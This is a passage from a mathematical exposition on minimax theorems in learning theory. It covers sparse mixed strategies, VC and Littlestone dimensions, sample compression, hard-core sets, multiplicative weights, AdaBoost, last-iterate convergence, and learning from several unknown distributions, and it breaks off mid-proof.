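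Reversing the roles bounds the size of $F$. If $H$ is finite, the adversary can draw just over $\ln|H|/(2\varepsilon^2)$ inputs from its optimal distribution, and for some draw every hypothesis has average loss at least $V-\varepsilon$. Taking those inputs as $F$ gives $V-\varepsilon\le V_F\le V$. This bound does not depend on the dimension of the input space. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so about 555 million inputs are enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

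This result is weaker than the grid bound. It applies only to $V_F$, and the learner's best mixture on $F$ may do badly on other inputs, as it did in the game with the single input 0.2. It also doesn't identify which inputs to take. We would have to sample them from the adversary's optimal distribution, which we don't know, and inputs drawn uniformly from $X$ may miss all the hard ones. If we can write down all the losses, *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm that reduces a given mixture to a smaller one without random draws. Regret-minimising play can find small mixtures from scratch.

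Lipton and Young use small sets of inputs to certify that a problem is hard. The hypotheses are now logical circuits, each described in $s$ bits, that answer a yes-or-no question about strings of $n$ bits. Suppose $n$ is large and any circuit that answers correctly on every string takes at least $27ns$ bits to describe. Then there is a list of $9s$ strings, which they call an anti-checker, such that every circuit of size $s$ is wrong on at least a sixth of the list. For $n=100$ and $s=1{,}000$, the list would contain 9,000 of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible strings.

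The proof uses sparse strategies for both players. If some mixture of size-$s$ circuits had an error probability well below 1/2 on every string, a majority vote of relatively few circuits from the mixture would be right on all $2^n$ strings. That vote would be a circuit of fewer than $27ns$ bits, which contradicts the assumption. So the value of the game is close to 1/2, and the adversary has a distribution on which every small circuit is wrong nearly half the time. Because there are at most $2^s$ circuits, a sample of strings from that distribution can replace it, with a sample size proportional to $s$.

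### Why the logarithm is necessary

Klein and Young prove in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* that some games require mixtures of this size. They fill the table of losses at random, making each hypothesis wrong on each input independently with probability $p$. With many hypotheses, the uniform mixture of all of them has expected loss close to $p$ on every input.

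Suppose the learner uses only $\ell$ hypotheses. On most inputs about a fraction $p$ of them are wrong, but on some inputs the fraction is noticeably higher by chance. The probability that it exceeds $p$ by $5\varepsilon p$ on a given input is roughly $e^{-c\,\varepsilon^2p\,\ell}$ for some constant $c$, because bounds like Hoeffding's are nearly tight for random bits. With $N$ inputs and $\ell$ well below $\ln(N)/(p\varepsilon^2)$, there are many such inputs. If the adversary picks one of them at random, each of the $\ell$ hypotheses is wrong with probability at least $(1+3\varepsilon)p$, so the learner's loss is at least that large however it weights the hypotheses. Klein and Young show that with high probability this holds for every choice of $\ell$ hypotheses at once.

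For fixed $p$, the two bounds grow at the same rate as long as $\ln(N)/\varepsilon^2$ is well below both $\sqrt N$ and the number of hypotheses, but their values can be far apart. With a million inputs, $p=1/4$ and a relative error of 10%, the lower bound with its explicit constant gives fewer than 3 hypotheses, while Hoeffding's inequality gives about 11,000.

In *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026) ask whether coordination between the players would help. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of choices and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by departing from the recommendation. Two independent sparse strategies also produce such pairs, and the number of pairs is the product of the strategies' sizes, of order $\ln^2(N)/\varepsilon^4$ when each player has $N$ choices. They prove that in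 the worst case a mediator can't manage with far fewer pairs, even in zero-sum games, if $\varepsilon$ is not too small relative to $N$. Their hard examples are again random tables.

### VC dimension in place of the logarithm

Unlike random tables, real classes of hypotheses usually have structure, and then the size of a sparse strategy need not depend on the number of choices. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) gives such a bound for 0-1 loss. If $H$ has VC dimension $d$, the adversary needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. The learner needs on the order of $d^*/\varepsilon^2$ hypotheses, where $d^*$ is the *dual* VC dimension, the size of the largest set of hypotheses such that, for each subset, some input is labeled positive by exactly the hypotheses in that subset.

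The proof replaces the step that applied Hoeffding's inequality to each opposing choice separately and added up the $N$ failure probabilities, which produced the factor $\ln N$. If the choices form a class of dimension $d$, a sample of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ can represent a distribution to within $\varepsilon$ for all of them simultaneously, even if there are infinitely many. Vapnik and Chervonenkis first proved a result of this kind, and later work improved the sample size to this order. For classifiers that split $r$-dimensional space by a hyperplane through the origin, both dimensions are at most $r$, so in ten dimensions the adversary needs on the order of $10/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, with an unspecified constant. This bound holds despite the jumps in the loss, which ruled out a grid.

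It follows that for a class with finite VC dimension, finite sets of inputs are always enough to approximate the sup-inf value as closely as we like, because we can replace a nearly optimal distribution for the adversary with a sample from it. The finite-sets game and the game with small intervals, where every $V_F$ was 0 and the sup-inf value was much higher, both have infinite VC dimension. Even when the VC dimension is finite, the learner may not be able to guarantee the sup-inf value. For example, the larger number game has VC dimension 1 and a duality gap of 1.

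### Compressing a labelled sample

Moran and Yehudayoff developed this version to answer a question that Littlestone and Warmuth asked in 1986. Suppose a single hypothesis in $H$ produces the correct labels for a long list of inputs. A *sample compression scheme* keeps a few of the labeled examples and a little extra information, and recovers all the other labels from them. If each hypothesis labels the points of an interval positive and everything else negative, the leftmost and rightmost positive examples are enough.

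Littlestone and Warmuth showed that a scheme of bounded size makes a class learnable from random examples. The scheme keeps a few examples, which alone determine the predictor, so the remaining examples are an independent test that the predictor has passed. With a scheme of size 10, about 3,800 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10% with probability 95%. Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every class with finite VC dimension has a scheme whose size does not grow with the list. Moran and Yehudayoff construct one as follows.

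1. For any distribution over the list, a learning rule needs only of order $d$ examples from the list to find a hypothesis in $H$ with error at most 1/3. This bounds the sup-inf value.
2. Consider all hypotheses that the rule can produce from so few examples. There are finitely many, so by von Neumann's theorem some mixture of them is right on each input in the list with probability at least 2/3.
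3. Replace the mixture by an equal-weight mixture of order $d^*$ hypotheses, with an error of at most 1/8. On each input, more than half of these are still right, since $2/3-1/8$ is about 0.54.
4. Keep the examples that produced these hypotheses, and note which examples belong to which hypothesis. To recover the labels, run the learning rule on each group and take a majority vote.

The scheme keeps on the order of $d\cdot d^*$ examples. If we used Hoeffding's inequality in step 3, this number would grow with the logarithm of the length of the list, as in an earlier boosting-based scheme by Freund and Schapire.

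In general, the size of the scheme is exponential in $d$, because $d^*$ can be almost as large as $2^{d+1}$. For hyperplanes through the origin in $r$ dimensions, the size is only of order $r^2\log r$. Some classes need size at least $d$, according to *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015), and Moran and Yehudayoff left open whether a size proportional to $d$ is always enough. Schemes for finite classes essentially yield schemes for infinite ones, by a compactness theorem of Ben-David and Litman cited in *Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes* (2015).

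### Hard-core sets

Suppose that every circuit of size $s$ gets a yes-or-no function $f$ wrong on at least a fraction $\delta$ (say 1%) of all $n$-bit strings. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that there is then a single distribution over the strings on which all somewhat smaller circuits do hardly better than guessing. This holds even though different circuits may fail on different strings, and each string may be easy for some circuit. The distribution gives no string a probability above $1/(\delta 2^n)$, so it is spread over at least a fraction $\delta$ of the strings. Its support is called a hard core of $f$.

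Noam Nisan found a proof that uses the minimax theorem. The adversary picks a set of $\delta 2^n$ strings and draws one uniformly from it, and the learner picks a circuit of some smaller size $s'$. If there is no hard core, then for every distribution over such sets, some circuit of size $s'$ is right with probability at least $(1+\varepsilon)/2$.

1. By the exchange, one mixture of circuits is right with probability at least $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ on average over every set of $\delta 2^n$ strings.
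2. Call a string bad if the mixture is right on it with probability at most $1/2+\varepsilon/4$. If the bad strings filled nearly a whole set of size $\delta 2^n$, the average over that set would be too low. A short calculation shows that there are at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)\,\delta 2^n$ of them.
3. Draw $k$ circuits from the mixture and let them vote. On a string that isn't bad, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a wrong majority by $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}$. If $k$ is just above $8\ln(2/(\varepsilon\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, this is less than $\varepsilon\delta/2$.
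4. Some draw therefore gives a vote that is wrong on fewer than $\delta 2^n$ strings in total. The vote is a circuit of size about $ks'$. If this is at most $s$, we have a contradiction.

The mixture must be sparse because a mixture over all circuits of size $s'$ would be far too big to count as a circuit of size $s$. The vote doesn't have to be right on every string, so $k$ depends on $\delta$ and not on the number of strings. For $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $k$ is about 6,100. If every circuit with ten million gates fails on at least 1% of the strings, then there is a distribution over at least 1% of the strings on which every circuit with about 1,600 gates succeeds less than 55% of the time.

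In this proof the distribution depends on $\varepsilon$, so a hard core for a success rate of 55% might be a poor one for 51%. Ben-David and Blais remove this dependence with their minimax theorem for ratios, which gives a single distribution that works for every $\varepsilon$ against circuits of size up to a constant times $\varepsilon^2s/\log(1/\delta)$.

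## Finding the learner's mixture by repeated play

Sampling at random from an optimal mixture gives a small mixture that is nearly as good, but it requires having the optimal mixture already. Repeated play removes that requirement. The learner and the adversary play the game for many rounds, the learner adjusts its mixture after each round, and the average of these mixtures is nearly optimal.

The learner has to adjust its mixture gradually. Procaccia (2026) considers a learner that always plays the hypothesis with the lowest total loss so far, in a game with two hypotheses and two inputs where each hypothesis is wrong on exactly one input. The adversary can predict the learner's choice and send the input it gets wrong, so the learner has loss 1 in every round. The better hypothesis is wrong in at most half of the rounds, so the learner's *regret*, its total loss minus that of the best single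 hypothesis in hindsight, is at least $T/2$ after $T$ rounds. The same argument applies to every other deterministic rule.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The learner does better if it keeps some weight on every hypothesis and changes the weights slowly. The multiplicative-weights algorithm, or Hedge, does this for a finite set of $N$ hypotheses. Every hypothesis starts with weight 1, and the learner fixes a step size $s>0$. Each round $t$ has three steps.

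1. The learner divides each weight by the total weight, which gives its mixture $Q_t$.
2. The adversary answers with the input $x_t$ on which $Q_t$ has the highest expected loss.
3. The learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis $h$ by $e^{-s\,\ell(h,x_t)}$, so hypotheses that did badly on $x_t$ lose weight.

After $T$ rounds the learner outputs the average mixture $\bar Q=\frac1T\sum_t Q_t$. The learner needs only the losses on inputs that the adversary has sent. Freund and Schapire count this as an advantage over linear programming, which requires the whole table of losses in advance.

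In the three-by-three example, where $h_i$ is wrong only on $x_i$, let each error halve a hypothesis's weight ($s=\ln 2$), and let the adversary break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered input. The first three rounds are:

| Round | Mixture | Input sent | Expected loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | $x_1$ | 0.33 | (0.5, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | $x_2$ | 0.40 | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |
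| 3 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | $x_3$ | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The weights are now equal again, so the same three rounds repeat forever. The average mixture is (0.26, 0.33, 0.41), with worst-case expected loss 0.41. Further rounds don't reduce this loss because the step is too large. With $s=0.1$ the sequence of inputs is the same, but the average mixture has worst-case expected loss 0.345, close to the value of 1/3.

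### Why the average mixture is nearly optimal

The proof first bounds the regret for any sequence of inputs. *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster* (Koehler, 2026) gives a short proof of this bound by tracking the total weight. Let $W_t$ be the total weight before round $t$ and $L_t$ the learner's expected loss in that round. The proof needs only Hoeffding's lemma, by which a random variable $Z$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $\ln\mathbb E\,e^{-sZ}\le -s\,\mathbb E Z+s^2/8$.

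1. In round $t$ the total weight shrinks by the factor $\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_t}e^{-s\ell(h,x_t)}$, so the lemma gives $\ln(W_{t+1}/W_t)\le -sL_t+s^2/8$.
2. The total starts at $N$. Adding up the rounds gives $\ln W_{T+1}\le \ln N-s\sum_t L_t+s^2T/8$.
3. The total is at least the weight of the best single hypothesis, so $\ln W_{T+1}\ge -s\min_h\sum_t\ell(h,x_t)$.
4. Combining the two bounds and dividing by $s$ gives

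$$\sum_t L_t-\min_h\sum_t\ell(h,x_t)\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{s}+\frac{sT}{8}.$$

The left side is the regret. The step size $s=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right side smallest, and the regret is then at most $\sqrt{T\ln(N)/2}$.

Now let the adversary send the worst input in every round, and let $\bar P$ be the distribution that picks one of the rounds $1,\dots,T$ at random and sends its input. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
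\overline V\;\le\;\max_x\,\mathbb E_{h\sim\bar Q}\,\ell(h,x)
&\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\max_x\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_t}\,\ell(h,x)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_t L_t\\
&\;\le\;\min_h\frac1T\sum_t\ell(h,x_t)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}\\
&\;=\;\min_h\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\bar P}\,\ell(h,x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}\;\le\;\underline V+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because no single input can give the average mixture a higher loss than the $Q_t$ incur on average when the worst input is chosen separately for each. The second line is the regret bound. The third holds because $\bar P$ is one of the distributions the adversary could have announced in advance.

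The formula for $T$ is the same as the one for sampling from an optimal strategy, so with 1,000 hypotheses and a permitted gap of 0.05, $T$ is 1,382. The step size is about 0.2, so a hypothesis loses 18% of its weight each time it is wrong. A sharper analysis can't remove the square root from the regret bound. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), Chen and Peng proved in 2020 that the regret of standard multiplicative weights can grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$ even with two choices on each side.

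As $T$ grows, the last term vanishes, so $\overline V\le\underline V$. Freund and Schapire thus proved von Neumann's theorem without a separating hyperplane, and their proof also constructs the learner's mixture. The set of inputs can be infinite, provided that a worst input exists or the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the worst loss.

The set $F$ of inputs sent during play, which has at most $T$ elements, is also a finite approximation. It satisfies $\min_h\mathbb E_{x\sim\bar P}\,\ell(h,x)\le V_F$, so the chain shows that $V_F$ is within $\sqrt{\ln(N)/(2T)}$ of the true value. $F$ replaces the sample from the adversary's optimal distribution, which nobody knows beforehand. The learner should still keep $\bar Q$ rather than solve the game on $F$, because the guarantee for $\bar Q$ covers all inputs.

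Freund and Schapire stress that the regret bound holds for any opponent. If the inputs are not chosen adversarially, some hypothesis may have an average loss far below the value of the game, and the learner will do nearly as well as that hypothesis.

### Reweighting the inputs: AdaBoost

Hedge stores one weight per hypothesis, which is impossible if the hypotheses are all the weight settings of a network. If the list of inputs is finite, the two players can swap methods. The adversary keeps a weight for each of the $n$ inputs, and the learner answers the resulting distribution $P_t$ with a hypothesis $h_t$ that has the lowest expected loss. The adversary then multiplies the weight of each input $x$ by $e^{s\,\ell(h_t,x)}$, so inputs that $h_t$ got wrong count for more in the next round. The same regret bound, now applied to the adversary, gives for every input

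$$\frac1T\sum_t\ell(h_t,x)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E_{x'\sim P_t}\,\ell(h_t,x')+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}\;\le\;V_F+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}},$$

where $F$ is the whole list. The learner's mixture consists of the hypotheses $h_1,\dots,h_T$ in equal parts, and $H$ may be infinite.

Freund and Schapire obtained a boosting algorithm from this swap. In each round, the learner needs only a hypothesis $h_t$ with error at most $1/2-\gamma$ under $P_t$, not the best one. After $T$ such rounds, at most a fraction $1/2-\gamma+\sqrt{\ln(n)/(2T)}$ of the hypotheses misclassify any given input. Once $T$ exceeds $\ln(n)/(2\gamma^2)$, this fraction is below one half, so an unweighted majority vote is correct on every input in the list. For 10,000 inputs and $\gamma=0.1$, that takes 461 rounds. Such a vote was already known to exist from the existence argument for boosting, and this algorithm computes one.

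Choosing $s$ and $T$ in this version requires knowing $\gamma$ in advance. AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire's better-known algorithm, avoids this by setting the step from the error $\varepsilon_t$ that $h_t$ actually has under $P_t$. It multiplies the weight of every correctly labelled input by $\varepsilon_t/(1-\varepsilon_t)$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The correctly labelled inputs, which had total weight $1-\varepsilon_t$, now have the same total weight as the incorrectly labelled ones. So $h_t$ has error exactly 1/2 under the new distribution, and the learner has to find a different hypothesis. In the final vote, $h_t$ has weight $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$, so more accurate hypotheses count for more.

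Three rounds are enough in the three-by-three example:

| Round | Distribution over inputs | Hypothesis | Error | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | $h_1$ | 1/3 | 0.69 |
| 2 | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | $h_2$ | 1/4 | 1.10 |
| 3 | (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | $h_3$ | 1/6 | 1.61 |

The vote is closest on $x_3$, where $h_3$ is wrong with weight 1.61 and the other two are right with combined weight 1.79. In general, if every error is at most $1/2-\gamma$, the vote after $T$ rounds is wrong on at most a fraction $e^{-2\gamma^2T}$ of the inputs. This fraction falls below $1/n$ after the same $\ln(n)/(2\gamma^2)$ rounds, and the vote is then right on every input.

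### When the search for the worst input is inexact

The chain of inequalities used the exact worst input in only one place, where it replaced $\max_x\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_t}\ell(h,x)$ by $L_t$. If the search instead finds an input whose expected loss is within $\eta$ of the worst, that step costs $\eta$ and the rest of the argument is unchanged:

$$\max_x\,\mathbb E_{h\sim\bar Q}\,\ell(h,x)\;\le\;\underline V+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}+\eta .$$

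The errors do not build up from round to round. With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,382 rounds and $\eta=0.02$, the worst-case loss of the learner's final mixture is within 0.07 of the value of the game.

The search can occasionally fail badly without weakening the bound much. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaces the best-responding adversary with any adversary whose own regret $R'(T)$ is small. This regret is the total loss that the most damaging single input would have caused if sent every round, minus the total loss that the adversary's inputs did cause. In the bound, $R'(T)/T$ replaces $\eta$. A search that is exact in 96% of rounds and falls short by 0.5 in the rest therefore adds at most 0.02. Slivkins's theorem also covers an adversary who runs Hedge over a finite list of inputs and never searches for a worst one.

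A search that always overlooks the same inputs is much more harmful. Suppose that in the three-by-three example the search never tries $x_3$. The adversary then sends only $x_1$ and $x_2$, the learner moves nearly all its weight to $h_3$, and the loss in each round falls towards zero, while the loss on $x_3$ approaches 1. Since $\eta$ is then close to 1, the bound is true but useless, and the learner cannot detect the problem from the record of play. Like the exchange method, this method needs a proven limit on the search error, at least for a final search against $\bar Q$.

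### Infinite classes and the Littlestone dimension

The regret bound grows with $\ln N$, so it is vacuous when $H$ is infinite. In the larger number game, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, because every mixture loses nearly 1 per round, while the largest integer named so far would have lost nothing. The regret is therefore close to $T$.

More generally, the chain of inequalities shows that a best-responding adversary can force regret of at least $T(\overline V-\underline V)$ in any game, so regret cannot grow more slowly than $T$ when the duality gap is positive. In the other direction, Slivkins gives a minimax theorem for infinite sets as an exercise. Its only substantial condition is that each player has an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than $T$.

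Learning theorists mostly study regret for classification in which the adversary also chooses the labels. In each round, the adversary sends an input, the learner predicts one of two labels, possibly at random, and the adversary reveals the label, which it must fix before the learner's draw. The labelled pair takes the place of the input $x$ in the game. Since the labels may be coin flips, the learner can't count on low loss, but low regret may still be achievable.

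How much the adversary can do depends on whether it must choose the inputs in advance. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, call the problem a fixed design if the learner knows the whole sequence of inputs beforehand and a sequential design if each input may depend on what has happened so far. For a fixed design, finite VC dimension is enough. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $T$ given inputs in at most

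$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom Ti$$

ways. The learner keeps one hypothesis for each of these labellings and runs Hedge on them. Threshold classifiers, for which $d=1$, label 1,000 integers in at most 1,001 ways, so the regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 59.

In a sequential design, the adversary can choose inputs by binary search over the same thresholds and label each input by a coin flip. If the range of possible thresholds contains at least $2^{1000}$ integers, it can do this for 1,000 rounds. Any learner is then wrong about 500 times, even though one threshold agrees with every label. The learner can't use the list of 1,001 labellings because it doesn't know in advance which inputs it will have to label.

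The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can continue in this way. Its definition uses binary trees with an input at each node and a branch for each label. The class *shatters* such a tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some hypothesis gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. The VC dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree in which all nodes at the same level carry the same input, so it is never larger than the Littlestone dimension.

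If the dimension is $d$, the adversary can force regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$. It divides the rounds into $d$ blocks and moves down the tree one node per block. In each block it sends the current node's input $T/d$ times, labels it by a coin flip each time, and then follows the branch for the more frequent label. The learner errs on half the rounds on average. In $m$ coin flips, the more frequent side exceeds $m/2$ by about $0.4\sqrt m$ on average, so the hypothesis that agrees with the chosen path makes about $0.4\sqrt{T/d}$ fewer errors per block than the learner, or $0.4\sqrt{dT}$ fewer in all.

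The learner can nearly match this. Suppose first that some hypothesis in $H$ labels every input correctly. On each input, the learner splits the hypotheses that fit all the labels so far by the label they give the new input, and predicts the label of the part with the higher Littlestone dimension. The two parts can't both have the same dimension as the set before the split, since joining their trees under the current input would then give a deeper tree for that set. So every error reduces the dimension by at least 1, and the learner makes at most $d$ errors.

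If no hypothesis is right in every round, the learner runs Hedge on a family of predictors, one for each choice of at most $d$ rounds, where $d$ is now the Littlestone dimension of $H$. Each predictor follows the rule just described but reverses its prediction in its chosen rounds, and treats its own outputs as the correct labels. For any $h$ in $H$, the rule makes at most $d$ errors on labels that come from $h$, so the predictor that reverses exactly the rounds with errors agrees with $h$ every time. There are again at most $\sum_{i\le d}\binom Ti$ predictors, and the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dT\ln T}$. The predictors may lie outside $H$.

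So regret can grow more slowly than $T$ exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Half-spaces, which classify points by the side of a hyperplane they lie on, fail this condition even though their VC dimension is finite. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018) found in *Online Learning* that half-spaces become learnable if random noise, even exponentially small noise, shifts every input after the adversary has chosen it. The binary search then fails because it needs twice the precision in every round and soon requires more than the noise allows.

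### Exchanging the order of moves in every round

Rakhlin and colleagues derive such results from a minimax theorem for the whole sequence of rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a mixture $Q_t$, the adversary chooses a distribution $P_t$, and both see the hypothesis $h_t$ and the input $x_t$ that they drew. Their identity for the lowest regret the learner can guarantee is

$$\begin{aligned}
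&\inf_{Q_1}\sup_{P_1}\mathbb E\;\cdots\;\inf_{Q_T}\sup_{P_T}\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\ell(h_t,x_t)-\inf_h\sum_t\ell(h,x_t)\Big]\\
&\qquad=\;\sup_{\mathbf P}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\inf_h\,\mathbb E_t\,\ell(h,x_t)-\inf_h\sum_t\ell(h,x_t)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

On the right, $\mathbf P$ ranges over joint distributions of the whole input sequence, and $\mathbb E_t$ is the average over $x_t$ given the earlier inputs. The proof exchanges inf and sup one round at a time, from the last to the first. To justify each exchange, Rakhlin and colleagues make the usual assumptions that the learner's mixtures form a weakly compact set and that the distributions available to the adversary in each round form a compact convex set. The adversary's set may be smaller than the set of all distributions, so the theorem also covers an adversary whose inputs are subject to noise.

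On the right-hand side, the learner knows the distribution of each input before it replies. For any fixed $h$, its best reply has expected loss no higher than that of $h$. The regret is therefore at most

$$\sup_{\mathbf P}\;\mathbb E\,\sup_h\sum_t\big(\mathbb E_t\,\ell(h,x_t)-\ell(h,x_t)\big),$$

which measures how far the total loss of some hypothesis can fall below its expected total by luck. No algorithm appears in this bound. It proves that a low-regret strategy exists in the same way that a bound on the sup-inf value proves that a good mixture exists.

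Rakhlin and colleagues prove that the adversary does no worse if it decides beforehand how each input will depend on the earlier inputs, without looking at the hypotheses the learner has drawn. The learner can also ignore its own past draws.

### Limits on computation

The computation can be long even when few rounds are needed, because Hedge updates $N$ weights in every round and the version that reweights inputs updates $n$. If both sets are too large to list, the players may still be able to compute best responses. For example, the learner could train a network and the adversary could search for inputs that the network gets wrong.

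Fictitious play uses only best responses to the opponent's past choices. It converges in every finite zero-sum game, but it can be slow. For games with $n$ choices on each side, Slivkins gives a worst-case error of order $t^{-1/n}$ after $t$ rounds and reports that this rate can't be improved. For $n=10$, halving the error can take about a thousand times as many rounds.

Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved in 2016 that no method that relies on best responses alone can be fast in every game. Even if each player can compute a best response to any mixture in a single step, approximating the value of a game with $N$ choices per player takes on the order of $\sqrt N$ steps in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. They also give an algorithm that achieves this. Without single-step best responses, the order rises to $N$, but even $\sqrt N$ is $2^{500{,}000}$ for a network with a million one-bit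 weights. The hard games have no structure for an algorithm to use, while classes of practical interest usually have some.

Instead of mixing, the learner could look for a single setting of its weights, paired with a single input, such that neither player can gain by a small change. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis studied this problem in 2021 for smooth losses that need not be convex in the learner's choice or concave in the adversary's, with linear constraints that may tie the two choices together. Approximate solutions exist if the tolerated error is large enough relative to the size of the permitted changes. Finding one is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. They also showed that any algorithm that only evaluates the loss and its gradient can need exponentially many evaluations.

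This result doesn't apply to Hedge, because expected loss is linear in both players' mixtures, however irregular the loss is in the weights and the inputs. But that irregularity still matters in step 2 of every round, where the adversary has to find a global maximum over inputs.

### The last mixture instead of the average

Averaging is simple when the learner's mixture is a list of probabilities. If the learner trains one large network and changes it every round, averaging means storing every version and drawing one at random, because a network with the averaged weights has no guarantee. Developers who train neural networks adversarially normally keep only the final version, so it is important to know how good the last round's strategy is.

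If the adversary always plays an exact best response, the learner can keep its best mixture instead of averaging. The loss in round $t$ is then the worst-case loss of $Q_t$. The average of these losses is at most $\underline V+\sqrt{\ln(N)/(2T)}$, so at least one $Q_t$ has a worst-case loss within that bound. In the three-by-three example, the best mixture is the uniform one from round 1. The last mixture may be much worse, since play in this example returns infinitely often to a mixture with worst-case loss 1/2.

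If both players run multiplicative weights, their mixtures drift until nearly all the weight is on a few choices, even when the solution uses every choice. *Optimistic* multiplicative weights corrects this by counting the most recent loss twice, as if the next round would resemble the last. If both players use it and the game has a unique solution, their current mixtures converge to that solution. The average also improves faster, with an error of order $\ln(d)/T$, where $d$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of choices. The optimistic regret bound depends on how much the losses change between rounds, so this speed requires an opponent who also moves gradually, unlike an adversary who jumps to the worst input each time.

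However, the last mixture can converge extremely slowly. For games whose unique solution gives every choice a positive probability, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace this to the smallest of those probabilities, $\delta$. Ignoring constants, the distance to the solution shrinks by a fixed factor every $e^{1/\delta}$ rounds. That is about 22,000 rounds for $\delta=0.1$ and nearly 500 million for $\delta=0.05$. They prove a matching lower bound, so a sharper analysis could not give a much faster rate. When a choice has almost no probability, multiplying its weight by a moderate factor hardly changes the mixture, and when $\delta$ is small, the players spend many rounds near such mixtures.

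No single bound on the last mixture can therefore hold for all games, even with two choices per player. Lazarsfeld and colleagues find a bound for the best round instead. In two-by-two games with a solution of this kind, the players in the best of the first $T$ rounds could gain only about $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, by switching to best responses. The earlier bound was of order $T^{-1/6}$. In some games, the probabilities in all the mixtures still stay far from those in the solution over a long period, but this doesn't matter to a learner who only wants low worst-case loss.

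Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, get round the problem by making the average the strategy that the players actually use. Each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights privately, producing mixtures $Q_t$ and $P_t$, but plays the averages $\bar Q_t$ and $\bar P_t$ of everything up to that round. The private algorithm needs to know how each hypothesis would have done against $P_t$, whereas the learner sees only the losses against $\bar P_t$. Because expected loss is linear, it can recover what it needs by subtraction:

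$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P_t}\,\ell(h,x)\;=\;t\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\bar P_t}\,\ell(h,x)-(t-1)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\bar P_{t-1}}\,\ell(h,x).$$

The mixture played in round $T$ is then within order $\ln(d)/T$ of optimal. The best earlier rate of order $1/T$ had a factor polynomial in $d$ instead of $\ln(d)$. The guarantee holds in every round, not only in a final round fixed in advance. Cai and colleagues require this because the problem is trivial if the players know the final round $T$. They could run any low-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds, then play the average of their mixtures from those rounds in the last one.

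The subtraction works only if the adversary also plays averages. Against an attacker who can send anything, the recovered losses can be as large as $t$, and the regret bound for the private algorithm becomes too weak to be useful. The method therefore suits training, where the developer controls both players. If each player learns only the payoff of its own choice in each round, Cai and colleagues prove that the last mixture still converges, but much more slowly, at a rate of about $T^{-1/5}$.

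## Learning from samples when the adversary picks among distributions

Repeated play requires the learner to know the loss of each hypothesis on whatever the adversary chooses. In many applications, the learner has only examples. Suppose fifty hospitals want to train a shared classifier for scans. Each hospital sees a different mix of patients, and the classifier should work well even at the hospital where it does worst. The hospitals can supply labelled scans, but nobody can write down the distributions those scans come from.

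We call these unknown distributions over labelled examples *sources* and write them $D_1,\dots,D_k$. The adversary picks a source instead of a single input, and the loss $\ell(h,i)$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels an example from $D_i$. Because the adversary has only $k$ choices, the finite minimax theorem applies, and the learner never has to mix more than $k$ hypotheses. The learner doesn't know the losses, so it has to estimate them from samples.

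### Treating the samples as the whole game

The Alignment Forum post on Taylor's idea is mainly about an adversary that reacts to the hypothesis, but a commenter considered one that picks from a fixed list of distributions. The commenter proposed drawing a sample from each distribution and playing a minimax strategy for the game in which each sample is treated as the entire distribution. They conjectured that this strategy is nearly minimax for the true game if $H$ has finite VC dimension $d$.

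This is correct, and the proof is short. Let $\hat\ell(h,i)$ be the fraction of the sample from $D_i$ that $h$ mislabels.

1. For a single source, a sample of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta'))/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to bring $\hat\ell(h,i)$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\ell(h,i)$ for all hypotheses in $H$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta'$.
2. Set $\delta'=\delta/k$. The probability that any of the $k$ samples is misleading is then at most $\delta$. Each sample now has size of order $(d+\ln(k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.
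3. If the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ for every hypothesis, they are also within $\varepsilon$ for every mixture, because the loss of a mixture is an average.
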